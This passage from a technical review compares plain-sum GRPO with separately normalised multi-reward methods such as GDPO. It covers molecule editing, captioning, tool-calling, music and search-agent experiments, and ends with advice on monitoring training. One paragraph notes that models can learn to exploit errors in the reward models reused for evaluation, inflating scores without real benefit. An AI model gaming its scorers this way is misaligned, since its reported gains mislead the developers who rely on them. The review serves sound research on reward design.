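Some application papers have also tried both methods. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to modify candidate drug molecules. The models had to improve some properties, keep others within a tolerance and preserve the molecule's core structure. The table shows how often a Mistral model improved the target properties while keeping the others stable, on property combinations close to its training data. The rate was 33.7% before this training.

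| How the properties were combined | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Non-linear function | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| Non-linear function, rescaled properties | 48.9% | 47.0% |

In the first row, both methods add the properties and make the model worse, but separate normalisation (GDPO) harms it more. This is surprising because the properties have different scales (the tolerance is 1.0 for one and 0.1 or 0.2 for the rest), which should favour separate normalisation. Perhaps GDPO magnified small, unimportant differences in properties that were already satisfactory, especially as the groups had only four molecules. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

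The last two rows compare normalisation less directly, because GRPO used a geometric mean of the property scores while GDPO used a smooth version of the minimum on the normalised scores. Replacing the arithmetic mean gained 15.5 points for GRPO and 27.8 for GDPO, and the methods then differed by only about two points. With a Llama model, GDPO led by 43.4% to 40.3% on familiar combinations of properties, but GRPO led by 37.2% to 35.6% on unfamiliar ones.

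A molecule has to meet every requirement, but in any weighted sum a large gain on one property can make up for failure on another. Changing the normalisation does not prevent this.

The captioning experiments by Ye and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the plain sum. As described earlier, plain-sum GRPO lowered their model's score for correct and complete captions, while separate normalisation raised it. The same happened on two other benchmarks. On CaptionQA, which tests whether a caption contains enough information to answer questions about the image, the untrained model scored 70.0, plain-sum GRPO 67.0 and separate normalisation 75.0. On CapArena, which compares captions in pairs, the corresponding scores were −34.0, −71.8 and −12.0.

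But other changes to the recipe did about as much harm as using a plain sum. Plain-sum GRPO scored 38.0 for correct and complete captions. Separate normalisation without length control scored 39.0. Without the rule that captions may only make claims about things a person could point to in the image, the score was 39.2, because the model filled its captions with fluent but empty commentary. A developer whose plain-sum run fails should therefore check the rewards as well as the normalisation.

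### Did the plain sum get a fair test?

None of these four comparisons used tuned weights for the plain sum. Both tool-calling teams gave every reward a weight of 1, even though correctness had six times the range of the others. Ye and colleagues also used equal weights, and Gao and colleagues used an ordinary average. Dividing each reward by a typical standard deviation, measured once before training, would have been a useful control. In the translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, fixed scales of this kind did only slightly worse than separate normalisation.

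Tuning the weights takes a lot of computing time, though. One tool-calling run took the Alibaba team 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs, so testing five sets of weights with five runs each would take 250 to 500 hours on the same machine. Separate normalisation removes arbitrary units without a search, which is a good practical argument for it. Tuning also can't always make the plain sum work. In NVIDIA's mathematics experiments, plain-sum GRPO stayed below the untrained model's accuracy on AIME at every length weight from 0.25 to 1.

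The choice of evaluation measure can also reverse the result. Both tool-calling papers report an overall score, which is the share of correct calls plus the average length reward and, with three rewards, the share of correctly formatted responses. Longer reasoning can therefore make up for wrong calls in this score, a trade few users would accept. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model with two rewards, plain-sum GRPO had more correct calls, but GDPO had the higher overall score (1.509 against 1.505) because its reasoning was slightly longer. On Qwen3-4B with three rewards, the overall scores were equal at 2.619, although GDPO made 11 fewer correct calls.

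Two of the projects also used their training rewards for evaluation. The Alibaba team scored helpfulness and harmlessness with the same reward models it used in training, and Gao and colleagues reused their property predictors. A model that learns to exploit errors in these scorers will get better results without any real benefit. API-Bank and the captioning benchmarks are better tests because they are separate from the training data and rewards.

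All the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the training used groups of four rollouts. Standard deviations estimated from so few rollouts are noisy, which may hurt separate normalisation more because it divides by several of them. Larger models may also start with near-maximum scores on some rewards, in which case the choice of normalisation would matter on fewer prompts.

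### The same argument in multi-task learning

Researchers had a similar dispute about networks that learn several tasks at once. The simplest approach is to minimise the sum of the tasks' losses, which measure how badly the network does on each task. Researchers proposed many specialised methods as improvements on this, most of which adjust the tasks' gradients, as PCGrad does.

Vitaly Kurin and colleagues (2022) tested these claims in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. They found that the unweighted sum matched or beat the specialised methods in common supervised and reinforcement learning settings, as long as training also used the standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task learning. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Kurin and colleagues suggested that many of the specialised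 methods worked partly as regularisers, so a simpler regulariser could provide the same benefit.

In the same year, Derrick Xin and colleagues published *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* In large experiments on language and vision tasks, they found that multi-task optimisation methods did not improve on what ordinary optimisation of a weighted average of the losses could achieve.

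Here too, a new method can look good because the plain sum it was compared with had poor weights or too little regularisation. The results also give a reason to doubt projection methods, which need a separate gradient for each reward, although Munn and colleagues found that projection improved results on robot tasks.

These results are less relevant to separate normalisation, which needs no extra gradients and so adds almost no computation. Plain-sum GRPO also divides by a standard deviation that changes from one group to the next, which causes many of its problems, and an ordinary sum of losses has no such step. Finally, a large enough network can often do well on all its tasks, but one response cannot be both very short and very detailed.

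### Who uses separate normalisation

Several 2026 projects use separate normalisation for their final models. Ye and colleagues use it for captions, and Kim and colleagues use it to turn note sequences into music programs. GD²PO and GPDPO build their versions on verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models. Other 2026 recipes, including several described in the first section, still add the raw rewards.

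The music project shows that the method can work well in practice. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.10 to 0.60 for reproducing the notes of real-world pieces, and from 0.54 to 0.61 for readability. Both rewards gave the same penalty to a program that did not run, so they did not conflict on the worst failures. But the main results compare the model with other language models and a rule-based converter, not with plain-sum GRPO, so they cannot show that the normalisation caused the gain.

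A search agent shows what can go wrong when a developer switches methods without changing the weights. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by sending several search queries at once. The answer reward runs from 0 to 1. If its final answer is at least partly right, the agent can also earn 0.1 for using enough queries and another 0.1 if its notes contain the right answer. The small size of these bonuses suggests that they are secondary, but GDPO removes the tenfold difference in scale. The table shows a group of four, with equal weights and without GDPO's batch step.

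| Rollout | Answer and bonuses | Plain-sum GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, both bonuses | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.02 | 3.87 |
| Right, no bonus | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| Wrong | 0, 0, 0 | −0.86 | −1.87 |
| Wrong | 0, 0, 0 | −0.86 | −1.87 |

Separate normalisation gives a correct answer without bonuses a slightly negative advantage. To keep the original priorities, a developer would have to weight each bonus at about 0.1 after normalising. The trained agent still had the highest average score of the methods in the paper's main comparison, but a plain sum would have followed the stated point values more closely.

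### What to watch during training

The average total reward can rise while the most important reward falls, so a developer should plot each reward separately. Gao and colleagues plotted each of the molecular properties over 300 steps and found that training on the arithmetic mean failed to keep every property within its safe range.

Reward curves are not enough to show whether a plain sum works well, so a separate test is still needed. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments with three rewards, plain-sum GRPO had a slightly higher average correctness reward than GD²PO over the last 50 training steps (1.42 against 1.40). On the API-Bank test, however, 59.8% of its calls were correct, compared with 62.5% for GD²PO.

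Ichihara and colleagues measure each reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. The training program already has the numbers needed to calculate this correlation within each group and average it over the groups where that reward varies. If the correlation for an important reward is far below 0.71, the value for two balanced, uncorrelated rewards, rescaling that reward may be enough.

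It also helps to record how often each reward varies within a group. A reward that varies in only 5% of groups can have a high correlation in those groups and still contribute little to training.

The share of rollouts with a reward conflict depends partly on group size, as well as on how often the rewards disagree. Xu and colleagues also track the share of response pairs that conflict, meaning that each response scores higher than the other on at least one reward. They leave out pairs with identical rewards. In the four-rollout example from the first section, half of the rollouts have a conflict, but only one of the six pairs does. Whether a pair conflicts does not depend on the other responses, so this measure is better for comparing runs with different group sizes.

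A falling conflict rate is not always a good sign, because the rate also falls when every response in a group gets the same score on one of the rewards, whether that score is the highest possible or zero.
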